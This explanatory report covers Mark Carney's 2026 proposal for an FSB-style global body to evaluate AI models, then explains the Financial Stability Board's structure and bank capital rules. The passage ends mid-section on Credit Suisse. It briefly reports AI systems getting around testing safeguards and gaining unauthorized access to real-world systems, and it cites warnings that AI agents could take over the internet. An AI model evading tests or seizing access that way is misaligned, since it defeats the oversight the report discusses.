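# Mark Carney's September 2026 call for a global technology stability body to oversee AI

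## What did Carney call for in September 2026, and what prompted it?

In the week of 14 September 2026, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney said in a Bloomberg interview that a global "technology stability" body would make sense for artificial intelligence (AI). His model was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that the G20 group of large economies created in 2009 to watch for risks to the world financial system and coordinate rules against them. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018 and was governor of the Bank of Canada and then the Bank of England before becoming prime minister in March 2025. Evan Solomon, his AI minister, was discussing a "technology stability board" with other governments within days of the interview.

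### The wording, the date and the setting

In an interview reported by the Canadian Press, a news agency, Carney spoke of a need for international coordination and said that "ultimately, a technology stability board, in our view, along the lines of" the FSB "would make sense". The story ran on 17 September as paNOW's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). It dated the interview only to "earlier this week" and didn't give the place. No transcript or recording seems to be publicly available. A second Canadian Press story, BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), ran on 22 September and also dated the remark to the week of the first story. The first story appeared early on a Thursday morning, so the interview probably took place between Monday 14 and Wednesday 16 September.

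On the Monday and Tuesday, Carney was hosting the Canada Investment Summit in Toronto, which he had announced as part of a plan to draw $1 trillion of investment into the country over five years. AFP, the French news agency, described the summit as part of his push to make the economy less reliant on an increasingly protectionist United States (*Carney sells Canada to global investors but says US ties still key*, Digital Journal, 2026). Carney also presented AI there as a business opportunity. According to Jones (2026), in *Carney pitches Canada's AI for All strategy to global investors*, he set out a national strategy that covered clean power, computing capacity, AI literacy and adoption by companies. By Wednesday he was in France, where he attended a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Neither Canadian Press story links the interview to the summit.

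The Canadian Press wrote that Carney "called for" the body, and that phrase has remained in use, but his quoted words were milder. "Ultimately" suggests that other steps would come first, though his reported words do not include what they would be. "In our view" presents the idea as his government's position rather than a passing thought of his own. "Along the lines of" means the body would resemble the FSB, but leaves open which features he would copy. "Would make sense" expresses support for an idea. Canada published no plan, draft charter or timetable with the statement, and Carney's reported remarks did not cover who would belong to the board, who would pay for it or what it could compel anyone to do.

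In the same week, at a conference in Montreal on 16 September, Solomon said that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in the development of safe AI by LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. That pledge had a recipient, a partner and a sum of money, while the technology stability board had none of these.

Still, Solomon said Carney had talked to other leaders about the body when he was asked at the Montreal conference whether Canada would lead the effort to set it up. He said these were "not conversations that are coming out of thin air" and that no one country was trying to take credit for them. Solomon raised AI safety with other G20 countries on Friday 18 September and the board itself with his G7 counterparts on Tuesday 22 September, adding that it would evaluate AI models before their release. The idea was therefore part of diplomatic discussions both before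 and after the interview. By 18 November it had apparently not produced an institution, since Carney was still warning about the absence of global governance in Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026).

### Frontier models and the testing of them

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training on very large amounts of text, computer code and other data, rather than from programmers writing them in line by line. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model that was at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Developers of a general-purpose model do not decide on a list of its abilities in advance, and much of what it can do is useful for both good and bad ends. Skill at finding flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair the software and the people who want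 to break into it. Many of these models now work as agents, which means that they pursue a goal over many steps, running programs and using websites with little human supervision.

Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public or customers can use it. Testers check whether the model can complete worrying tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network or explaining how to make a dangerous pathogen. They may switch off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse, because safeguards can fail or be removed and the testers want to know what the model can do without them. Other tests look for bad conduct, such as deceiving the people the model works for or getting around limits they have set. The developer can then retrain the model, add protections, sell it only to selected customers or withhold it.

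If a model breaks into the simulated network in such a test, the testers know that it has the ability. They learn much less when it fails, because it might have succeeded with better instructions or additional tools, which users will have months to find after release. So a failed attempt before release offers some reassurance but falls well short of a guarantee that the model lacks the ability.

Companies run most of these tests on their own models. Several governments have also set up AI security institutes, public bodies whose technical staff test advanced models and study their risks. Britain founded the first, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Canada founded its own AI Safety Institute in 2024 and gave it $50 million in the country's recent national AI strategy. These institutes don't license models the way a medicines regulator licenses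 drugs, and they have depended largely on developers' willingness to give them access. Solomon said a technology stability board would evaluate models before release, which companies and some national institutes already do. In his reported remarks, he did not say whether the board would do its own testing or coordinate theirs.

### The summer of 2026

Carney had been comparing AI with finance since at least June, when US export restrictions forced Anthropic to suspend two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* (2026) reports that he spoke to reporters in Ireland on Sunday 14 June, shortly before a G7 summit, and likened dependence on a few powerful models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis. He had discussed AI with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, for 45 minutes on the Friday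 night, according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026), and he warned that the issues were too complex for the summit to end in a declaration of victory. In June he was worried about losing access to models, or about many users depending on the same few. That differs from the fear of AI escaping human control, which took over the debate in September, though a former central banker could reasonably see both as risks to a whole system.

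On 31 August Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders", as Fitzgerald reported in *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (2026). Bailey was writing to the G20 as chair of the FSB, Carney's old institution. His letter tied the dangers of the models themselves more closely to finance, and in it he asked regulators around the world to make the safe release of advanced models a priority.

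PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports Bailey's concern that increasingly autonomous AI systems could exploit weaknesses in computer security, and that disruption at one institution could then spread through the international financial system. According to Vasques (2026), in *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, he wanted jurisdictions to strengthen cybersecurity and take more preventive measures to correct vulnerabilities.

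Bailey wrote as chair of the FSB, and his concern was the safety of the financial system. Two weeks later, Carney went further and suggested a separate board for the technology. The two proposals still overlap closely, because Bailey had asked for safer releases across borders and Carney's minister said the new body would examine models before release. Carney, a former FSB chair, also modelled his proposed institution on the FSB. He may have had Bailey's letter in mind, but that is an inference.

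### The warnings from inside the industry

When chatbots first reached the general public, Bengio, one of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, had already voiced fears that AI might threaten humanity's survival. The Canadian Press noted that such warnings then largely dropped out of the headlines, as an American administration hostile to regulation took office and several governments, including Canada's, shifted their focus to AI's economic benefits.

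In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote on the social network X that neither company was behaving responsibly. He accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, and a self-improving version would design its own successors, which could make progress too fast for people to supervise. Coxon added that the people building the technology sincerely believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was in a position to have heard what his colleagues believed, but his claim is weaker evidence of what the models can do, since those colleagues could be sincere and mistaken.

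The resignation quickly drew a response from the Canadian government. By 9 September, Solomon had told reporters that the government was following the situation at Anthropic and that solutions existed, as the Canadian Press reported in BNN Bloomberg's *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher quits over safety fears* (2026).

On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the AI industry needed to slow down. He warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The Associated Press reported his remarks in BNN Bloomberg's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), adding that he had outlined a plan for companies and governments to keep increasingly capable models under the control of responsible people. His statement came days after two former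 Anthropic safety researchers publicly raised concerns. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), Amodei called the pace of development a warning sign and admitted that he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress.

Two rivals supported him over the same few days. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk, who heads the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right".

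Companies that want to slow down each have a reason to wait for the others, because a developer that pauses alone loses customers and researchers to those that carry on. An agreement among them could solve this, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Amodei therefore asked the US government to loosen antitrust restrictions so that companies could work together on safety. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called that request a red flag, and the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, suspected that a slowdown would suit the American companies already in front. Their suspicion is partly fair, since a leader does gain if everybody stops where they are, but it fits Coxon less well because he had attacked both of his former employers.

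Governments face a version of the companies' problem. A government that restrains its own developers may worry that developers elsewhere will overtake them, and countries set up coordinating bodies to deal with this kind of difficulty. This is consistent with Carney's stated reason for the board, a need for international coordination. However, The Canadian Press did not report him tying the proposal to Coxon, Amodei or any single event, and his June comparison with 2008 and Solomon's account of earlier talks both suggest that the idea was already forming. The September alarm more likely explains why an interviewer and an audience were ready for the proposal that week.

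In Montreal on 16 September, Solomon called the growing appetite for regulation a "good thing". Asked whether AI posed an existential risk to humanity, he avoided a direct answer and said that the government took all the risks seriously. He added that such warnings were not new and that Canada had already acted on them, citing the AI Safety Institute as an example. Support for a technology stability board did not commit the Canadian government to Coxon's view of the danger.

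### Trump's opposition

In a post that the Canadian Press quoted on 17 September, US President Donald Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed as a hoax the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He attributed the growing calls for regulation to a conspiracy. This put him at odds with Carney and with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading US AI companies.

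The disagreement was visible at the United Nations in New York on 22 September, the day Solomon spoke to his G7 counterparts about the board. Canada and 19 other countries issued a joint statement there supporting stronger oversight of AI, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate it, according to the Canadian Press report *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

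## What would the body do, and what case did Carney make for it?

Canadian officials have given the technology stability board one concrete task, evaluating AI models before their release. They have also spoken of regulation, and in November Carney proposed that countries monitor AI and share lessons from incidents. These jobs need different staff, powers and information, and nobody in the Canadian government has publicly explained how they would fit together. Carney's case for an international body is clearer, though he argued for only part of it and assumed the rest.

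### The functions officials have named

Carney first compared such a body to the FSB about three months before the September interview. On 17 June, at a working lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international forum on advanced AI. According to Axios' *New global order* (2026), Altman wanted it to set globally accepted standards for testing, provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give countries a place to cooperate. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that Carney likened such a forum to the FSB. *G7 leaders and tech CEOs look for common front on AI standards* (Hemmadi, 2026) attributes this account to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, and adds that Carney reportedly said Washington could take the lead.

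The lunch was closed to the press, so this account comes from the company whose chief executive had proposed the forum. It agrees with what Carney said publicly in September, but the June forum had a narrower membership and an additional purpose. Lehane described it as a place for democratic countries to work out standards, which he hoped would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". The US government had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models days before.

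Carney returned to the comparison in mid-September, but his reported remarks included no specific function for the board. Solomon described one on 22 September, after speaking with his G7 counterparts. The Canadian Press, in a story carried by BNN Bloomberg, paraphrased him as saying that the board "would evaluate AI models for testing before they are released". He probably meant that the board would test the models, but the wording could also mean that it would decide which models need testing, and the story includes no direct quotation that settles this.

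On the same day, Carney signed the 20-country statement at the United Nations. The signatories said that UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards and enable verification, meaning ways for parties to check that others are keeping an agreement without relying on their word. It would also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, a measured level of ability at which stronger safeguards or consultations are meant to begin. The institution is not called a technology stability board in the passages quoted by the Canadian Press, and "explore" commits the signatories to very little. Still, the statement contains the fullest list of functions that Carney has signed.

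Solomon used a broader phrase on 23 September, when he told reporters in Ottawa that Canada was "absolutely advocating alongside our partners" to set up "regulation on AI safety and reliability", BNN Bloomberg reported. Reliability covers more than the dangers that had alarmed people that month, since a model that often gives wrong medical advice is unreliable even if it could never take over a computer network. The Canadian Press described the board in the same story as one "to regulate AI", but those are the reporter's words. Solomon may have been describing what Canada wanted from the talks as a whole rather than the board's powers.

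Carney suggested two further tasks on 18 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, a meeting of 21 economies around the Pacific. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026), drawing on AFP, reported that he proposed developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents as starting points for cooperation. AFP did not say who would organise this work or how countries would take part. EconoTimes' account does not mention a technology stability board, so it is an inference that Carney meant the board to take on these tasks.

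### A tester, a rule-maker or a watcher of risks

Solomon's statement of 22 September describes a body that would test AI models. Such a body would need to examine each model individually and finish before the developer releases it. It would also need engineers, a lot of computing power and a way to protect the developer's secrets.

The phrase "regulation on AI safety and reliability" suggests a body that makes rules. It would decide what every developer must do, such as which tests to run and which results are too dangerous to accept, so it would need officials who can commit their governments. It could spend years on a rule and might never examine a model itself. Its rules would take effect only if countries wrote them into national law or companies chose to follow them.

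The proposals from Shenzhen fit a body that monitors risks. It would collect reports from companies and governments about models that had failed or misbehaved, look for patterns and warn everyone else. It could do much of this without access to any unreleased model. But it would learn about many dangers only after something had gone wrong, whereas a body that tests models tries to find them beforehand.

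One institution could combine the three. Its members might agree on a common set of tests, have national AI security institutes run them, and use the board to compare results and circulate incident reports. This arrangement would fit everything Carney and Solomon have said and would most closely resemble the FSB. The Financial Stability Board (2026) says it coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies, and promotes policies that those authorities then carry out. It leaves bank inspections to national supervisors. So if Solomon meant that the board's own staff would test models, he gave it a task that the FSB doesn't perform. No Canadian official has publicly said which version the government prefers.

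Carney's emphasis also changed between September and November. Monitoring and shared lessons require much less of a country than handing over its companies' unreleased models, and he proposed them at a summit whose members include both the United States and China. He may have chosen them because more governments could accept them, or they may be the earlier steps that his "ultimately" in September implied. Neither explanation is in his reported remarks.

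### What officials have left open

The middle column of the table below is inferred. It shows what the board would look like if Canada copied the FSB closely, which Carney has not committed to doing.

| Feature | What Canadian officials have stated | What the FSB comparison implies | What is unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Evaluate models before release | Watch for risks and coordinate national authorities | Whether the board or national institutes would run the tests |
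| Members | No list; Solomon raised the board with the G7 | Public authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States and China | Which countries would join, and whether companies would have seats |
| Legal force | Solomon spoke of "regulation" without saying what would bind whom | Soft law: agreed standards that do not bind in law | Whether members would have to legislate |
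| Secretariat | Nothing | A small staff in Basel, Switzerland | Location, size and technical expertise |
| Budget | Nothing | Money mainly from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own | Who would pay, and how much |
| Access to models | Nothing beyond the evaluation itself | Information that comes largely through national authorities | Whether developers would have to hand over unreleased models |
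| Power to delay a release | Nothing about the board | None | What would happen after a bad test result |

The last two rows matter most for Solomon's version of the board. An evaluator that depends on invitations sees only the models that developers choose to show it. If the evaluator has no power to delay a release, a developer can launch despite a worrying result, although publishing the result might still embarrass the company or lead a national government to act.

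Before the board had a name, Carney had touched on delaying the release of AI models. At Trinity College Dublin on 13 June, he spoke of the importance of "sharing the defences, having common standards" and "not releasing models that have that power before others are ready", as reported in CP24's *Carney says G7 no longer ‘runs the world or pretends to’* (2026). He called this an imperative, but did not say who would judge when the others were ready or make a developer wait until then.

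### Carney's argument

Carney does not appear to have set out his full case in any one speech. His remarks between June and November, taken together, support the following reconstruction:

1. The risks of AI cross borders.
2. No state can manage those risks alone.
3. No institution now does the job.
4. Finance shows that states can build one.

Conclusion: states should create an international body for AI along the lines of the FSB.

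Carney argued most for **Premise 1**. In Dublin he linked powerful models to systemic risk from hacking and cyber attacks. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads and damages a whole system. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can expose any hospital or bank that uses the software, even if the model's developer is in another country. His call for shared defences makes sense given this risk, because a country that has not yet repaired its systems becomes easier to attack as soon as a company releases the model elsewhere.

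The next day he added an argument about dependence, which he illustrated with the 2008 crisis. In Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026), he said that the loss of Anthropic's models was something that "can happen with over-reliance on certain models". Here the shock that crossed the border was the loss of the technology, which could happen without the models misbehaving.

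The signatories of the September statement at the UN offered more direct evidence, writing that capable AI systems had recently been getting around testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". This supports the claim that the systems can be dangerous, and computer networks connect countries, but the quoted passage doesn't describe a particular incident or how far the damage spread.

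In Shenzhen Carney went further and named risks to the economy, biosecurity, democracy and human dignity. Press reports listed these without his reasoning for why each one requires global governance, and the risks do not support that premise equally well. Biosecurity is the clearest case, since an infectious disease made with a model's help would not stay in one country. The economic risk fits his argument about dependence. The risk to democracy is partly international because disinformation can come from abroad, but each country runs its own elections and can write its own rules for them.

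Human dignity is the hardest of the four to fit. Many of the harms that might come under it, such as abusive deepfakes or a chatbot that encourages a child to self-harm, happen to people whom a national legislature can protect. In June, Carney's own government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose on the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly, including procedures for cases that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. Such a law might be easier to enforce with foreign help, but in introducing it the government assumed that one country can do a good deal alone.

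**Premise 2**, that no state can manage the risks alone, therefore holds for some of his risks but not others, and it also depends on which state he means. Before the G7 summit, Carney explained in *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy* why Canada in particular is exposed. The country depends heavily on foreign suppliers for computing power, cloud services and data storage, and it "lacks the leverage to push back". He warned that others could use AI as a weapon against Canada, as they could with payment systems and supply chains. This is a fairly strong argument that a middle-sized country cannot control AI by itself when most of the leading developers are based elsewhere.

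The argument is much weaker for the United States, which had shown that same month that it could withdraw two leading models from the rest of the world on its own authority. Washington might still need other countries, because it cannot directly restrain developers in China or repair computer systems abroad, but Carney's reported remarks do not make this point. He assumed that what is true of Canada is true of every state, including the United States, whose cooperation would matter most to a board that tests American models.

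Carney's approach to AI in the June strategy speech was largely national. He promised that Canadians would be "masters in our own house" and that the government would expand Canada's AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate models and track emerging risks. He also promised to raise child safety and cloud safety standards at the G7, but he did not propose a global body to oversee AI. At the summit later that month, he compared Altman's proposed forum with the FSB, so the international part of his policy seems to have developed quickly, or at least to have been left out of his main domestic speech.

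Carney asserted **Premise 3**. In Dublin he described AI as effectively unregulated, and in Shenzhen he called the absence of global governance "an enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop frameworks for it. If he meant that no international body has authority over frontier models, he was right. But "effectively unregulated" goes too far as a description of AI in general, because the European Union has had an AI law in force since 2024 and several countries have institutes that test models. The FSB said in August that it was looking at what it could do about frontier AI "within its mandate and expertise", but that mandate covers finance, which leaves out most of the risks on Carney's list. To defend the premise more fully, Carney would have to explain why governments could not extend or connect the institutions they already have, and he has not done so publicly.

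**Premise 4** is almost entirely an assumption. Carney argued in June that trouble can spread in AI as it does in finance, but that does not show that the same remedy would work. He would also need to say that the FSB has made finance safer and that an AI body would have whatever made the FSB work. His reported remarks include neither claim. His seven years as the FSB's chair give him unusual knowledge of how such a board operates, and also a reason to think well of it.

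Even if all four premises are true, they make a stronger case for international coordination in general than for any one of the bodies Canadian officials have described. When Carney first made the comparison with 2008, on 14 June, he drew a different lesson from it. He told reporters that "we will have done something wrong" if countries did not "build out and diversify", meaning that they should have more models to rely on. Diversifying would help a country that loses access to a foreign model, and it would not require a global board. It could even make a board's work harder, since more countries with their own advanced models would mean more developers to test and more governments that have to agree.

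## How does the Financial Stability Board work?

The FSB cannot order a government or a bank to do anything. Its members agree on common standards, implement them at home and review one another's progress. Carney's comparison with AI depends on this arrangement having made finance safer. The evidence is fairly good that the largest banks can now absorb bigger losses, but much weaker that governments will let investors bear those losses when a bank fails.

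### From the Forum to the Board

The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7 set up the FSB's predecessor, the Financial Stability Forum, in February 1999. They were acting on recommendations from Hans Tietmeyer, then president of Germany's central bank, according to a history by the FSB (2018). The Forum had an ambitious mandate but little influence. New Rules for Global Finance wrote in its *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013) that the Forum had played a "very low key role" until the crisis that began in 2007 exposed its failure.

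G20 leaders replaced the Forum with the FSB at their London summit in April 2009 and gave the new body a broader mandate. Timothy Geithner, the US Treasury secretary, called it "in effect, a fourth pillar" of the world economic system, alongside the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization. Unlike those three, which are based on treaties, the FSB has only a charter. G20 leaders endorsed the charter in September 2009 and a stronger version in June 2012. In January 2013 the FSB became a non-profit association under Swiss law, which made it a separate legal entity but gave it no authority over its members.

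### Members, decisions and legal status

The *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) gives seats to public authorities. Canada's are the Department of Finance, the Bank of Canada and the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks. The United States and China also have three authorities each. Members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, plus the European Central Bank and the European Commission. The other members are four international institutions, including the IMF and the World Bank, and six specialist bodies, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the world's rules on bank capital. Commercial banks have no seats, though the chair can invite private companies to particular sessions. About 70 other jurisdictions take part through six regional groups but have no say in the final decisions.

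The Plenary, which includes every member, makes those decisions. It adopts standards, approves the budget, admits members and appoints the chair, always by consensus, so one member can hold up a standard that all the others want. The members' representatives are central bank governors, heads of supervisory agencies and deputy finance ministers, or their immediate deputies. Consensus helps when standards are put into practice, because many of these representatives run the agencies that have to apply them.

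The secretariat is housed at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and members can lend it staff. National officials do much of the technical work through standing committees on vulnerabilities, regulation and the implementation of standards. A fourth committee handles the budget.

The charter "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations," according to Article 23. Members commit to implementing international financial standards, keeping their financial sectors open and transparent, and undergoing peer review, in which other members check whether a country has put agreed standards into practice. But the charter does not provide for fines. The Plenary reviews members' eligibility from time to time, though expelling a major financial centre would defeat the purpose of having a global board.

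FSB commitments are not legally binding, but countries have several reasons to follow them. Their leaders endorsed the commitments at G20 summits, and the FSB publishes reports on which countries have kept them. Foreign regulators may also be suspicious of banks from a country with lax rules. These pressures would not sway a government determined to refuse, so the system works best for rules that most members already partly support.

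### From a risk to a national rule

The FSB's work on a problem runs through five steps:

1. Members look for weaknesses in the financial system. A standing committee monitors markets and proposes action to the Plenary, and the FSB runs "early warning exercises" with the IMF.
2. Members agree on a standard. The specialist bodies write most of them: the Basel Committee for banks, for example, and a separate association of supervisors for insurers. The FSB steps in where no specialist body covers the problem or where it cuts across several of them, and it consults the public on its proposals.
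3. Each country writes the standard into its own laws or regulations. Only national legislatures and regulators can do this.
4. Members monitor the results and review one another. A review may cover a single country or compare all of them on one subject.
5. The FSB reports to the G20. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, did so most recently on 12 October, ahead of a meeting in Bangkok.

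The FSB's process is slow. After the 2008 crisis, members wanted large banks to carry enough loss-absorbing debt to fail without public money. The FSB put a proposal out for consultation in November 2014 and issued the final standard a year later. It took full effect in January 2022 for banks based in advanced economies, and those based in emerging markets have until January 2028.

### The list of systemic banks

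The FSB is best known for its list of global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage to the world's financial system. It published the first list in November 2011 and releases a new one every November. Banks on the list must hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors or lenders lose anything.

The Basel Committee devised the scoring method, which BIS's *The G-SIB framework* (2018) summarises. It has five categories:

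- size
- links with other financial institutions
- how hard it would be for another bank to take over its services
- activity across borders
- complexity

Each category counts for a fifth of the score and measures the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks. If a bank accounts for 4% of the sample's cross-border activity and 2% of the total in each of the other four categories, its score is the average of the five figures, or 2.4%. Because scores are relative, a bank's score can rise when other banks in the sample shrink. Supervisors may override the result, but only within strict limits.

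Banks above a cutoff go into one of five buckets, each with its own capital surcharge. The highest bucket is empty and has always served mainly as a deterrent. If a bank ever entered it, the Basel Committee would add a sixth, so that growing further would still mean a higher surcharge.

The latest list, published on 25 November 2026, has 29 banks, the same number as in 2025 (Yicai Global, *FSB Keeps China's Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets*, 2026). Only two changed bucket. The surcharge will rise to 2% for France's BNP Paribas and fall to 1% for Japan's Mitsubishi UFJ (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026). Under the timetable in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), an increase applies from the January fourteen months after publication, so BNP Paribas has until January 2028 to meet the higher surcharge. A reduction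 takes effect at once unless the national authority delays it.

That national authority, not the FSB, makes the bank comply. If a bank falls short of its surcharge, its supervisor must agree a plan with it to restore the capital, and the bank faces limits on dividends in the meantime.

### What a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets must hold

Regulators express these requirements as percentages of risk-weighted assets. A safe government bond adds little to the risk-weighted total and a risky loan adds a lot, so a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets usually has well over $1 trillion of total assets.

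Besides the surcharge, systemic banks must meet the standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, which combines ordinary capital with long-term debt that authorities can write off or turn into shares if the bank fails. The FSB (2015) set the minimum at 16% of risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022. For this bank, 18% is $180 billion. The surcharge comes on top of this minimum, according to *Total loss absorbing capacity* by the bank lobby group AFME, and the bank must meet it with common equity, the money that belongs to ordinary shareholders.

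| Bucket | Banks on the 2026 list | Surcharge | Surcharge on $1 trillion | Surcharge plus the 18% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.0% | $10 billion | $190 billion |
| 2 | 7 | 1.5% | $15 billion | $195 billion |
| 3 | 5 | 2.0% | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| 4 | 1 (JP Morgan Chase) | 2.5% | $25 billion | $205 billion |
| 5 | 0 | 3.5% | $35 billion | $215 billion |

Every bank also needs a capital conservation buffer of 2.5%, which adds $25 billion to each row, so a bank in bucket 3 would hold at least $225 billion. Regulators can add a further buffer when lending is growing too fast and may set a higher surcharge than the international one.

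A second test guards against risk weights that make a bank look safer than it is. Loss-absorbing capacity must equal at least 6.75% of the bank's total exposures, with no adjustment for risk. If this bank had $2.5 trillion of exposures, the second test would require about $169 billion, which the $180 billion would already cover. Above about $2.67 trillion of exposures, the second test would set the minimum. At $3 trillion, for example, the bank would need $202.5 billion.

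The debt is there to rebuild the bank's capital if it fails. Suppose that its $180 billion consists of $80 billion of capital and $100 billion of long-term bonds, leaving the buffers aside, and that it loses $80 billion. Before 2008 the government would probably have had to put in public money or let the bank collapse. Under the new rules the authorities carry out a bail-in, wiping out the shareholders and converting the bonds into new shares. The bank then has $100 billion of fresh capital and can open on Monday morning, owned by its former bondholders. A bail-in is one form of resolution, which means managing a bank's failure so that its vital services continue and investors bear the losses. BIS's *TLAC* (2017) explains that the bonds must rank below deposits so that depositors are not exposed to the same losses.

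Holding this much costs money, because investors want higher interest on debt that authorities can wipe out. Before the standard took effect, experts from the FSB, the Basel Committee and the BIS estimated that it would raise the average borrower's interest rate by 0.022 to 0.032 percentage points, or $22 to $32 a year on a $100,000 loan. They put the cost to the economy at up to 0.028% of GDP a year and the benefit from fewer and milder crises at 0.15% or more. The institutions that wrote the rule made these forecasts, but the benefit would still exceed the cost even if they had overstated it several times over.

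### Carney's years as chair

Carney became chair in November 2011, the same month as the first list. In June 2012 G20 leaders endorsed the revised charter and agreed to give the FSB legal personality and more financial independence. In an announcement carried by Mondo Visione (2012), he said the changes would allow "a more continuous and visible role in crisis prevention". Carney has therefore already led one international body as it changed from a loose arrangement among governments to a permanent organisation, although G20 leaders had called for the change before he could have had much influence on it.

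The rule on loss-absorbing capacity was the largest reform of Carney's chairmanship. When the FSB issued it in November 2015, he called it "an essential element for ending too-big-to-fail for banks" and said systemic banks would be able to fail without putting public funds at risk. The same year, the FSB set up a task force under Michael Bloomberg to draft voluntary standards for how companies disclose climate risks. In 2017 it published a framework for testing whether its reforms had worked. Carney stepped down in late 2018.

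It is hard to say how much credit Carney deserves for this. The chair convenes the Plenary, oversees the secretariat and speaks for the board, but cannot adopt a standard without consensus. The Basel Committee designed the scoring method, and national authorities had to turn the standards into rules. The record does show that Carney knows how to get a large group of governments to agree on something technical and expensive, though he did so when a crisis had made them willing.

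### The FSB's evaluation of its own reforms

The FSB (2021) found that its reforms had made large banks more resilient and easier to resolve, with net benefits to society. Measures of systemic risk and moral hazard (the temptation for a bank to take excessive risks because it expects a rescue) had improved. But some countries had not fully implemented the resolution rules, and authorities often lacked the information to judge how a bail-in would affect the wider economy. Lending had also been moving to non-bank firms, where these rules don't apply.

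This evidence is respectable but has two weaknesses. The working group, chaired by Claudia Buch of Germany's central bank, came from the authorities whose reforms it was judging. Few banks had gone through resolution in the previous decade, as the FSB (2021) acknowledged in its preface to the full report, so the group relied on indirect signs such as whether investors seemed to expect losses. Banks did absorb the shock of the pandemic, but governments and central banks were supporting the whole economy on an unprecedented scale at the time.

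The economist Martin Hellwig was less satisfied in *Twelve years after the financial crisis*, an article based on his response to the FSB's consultation. He accepted that there had been progress but said authorities still had no good way to deal with banks with vital operations in several countries. They also had not settled who would lend to a bank during its resolution, how to value it in time for a bail-in or what public money should back the process. He listed the politics of bank resolution as another important gap.

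### Uneven adoption

Some of the differences between countries are deliberate. Emerging markets got six extra years to reach the full minimum for loss-absorbing capacity, which affects the five Chinese banks on the list. The international requirements are also minimums, so countries can demand more from their banks.

Other differences come from mistrust. A global bank has subsidiaries abroad, and the countries that host them want money set aside locally in case the parent fails to support the subsidiary. Under the standard, each host can require between 75% and 90% of what the subsidiary would need if it stood alone. For a subsidiary that would need $50 billion, that is $37.5 billion to $45 billion. The bank lobby groups BPI, GFMA and IIF told the FSB that the US Federal Reserve had set its figure at 89%, near the top. They had an obvious interest in a lower figure, but money locked up in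 New York can't help a subsidiary in trouble in London, and if every host demands the maximum, a global bank becomes harder to rescue as a whole. The American choice was within the rules, so a peer review would not have found a breach.

The FSB did check on adoption, publishing the *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019) that it had promised when it issued the standard. But monitoring can only show whether a country has the right rules in place, and a resolution rule matters mostly when a government has to decide whether to use it.

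### Credit Suisse

That weekend came in March 2023 for Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, which was on the FSB's list and had been in difficulty for years. In October 2022 clients withdrew as much as 15 billion Swiss francs a day, and the bank survived because it had about 230 billion in cash and assets it could sell quickly. Withdrawals started again after Silicon Valley Bank failed in the United States. By Sunday 19 March, Credit Suisse could not continue on its own, even though its capital was still above the legal requirement.

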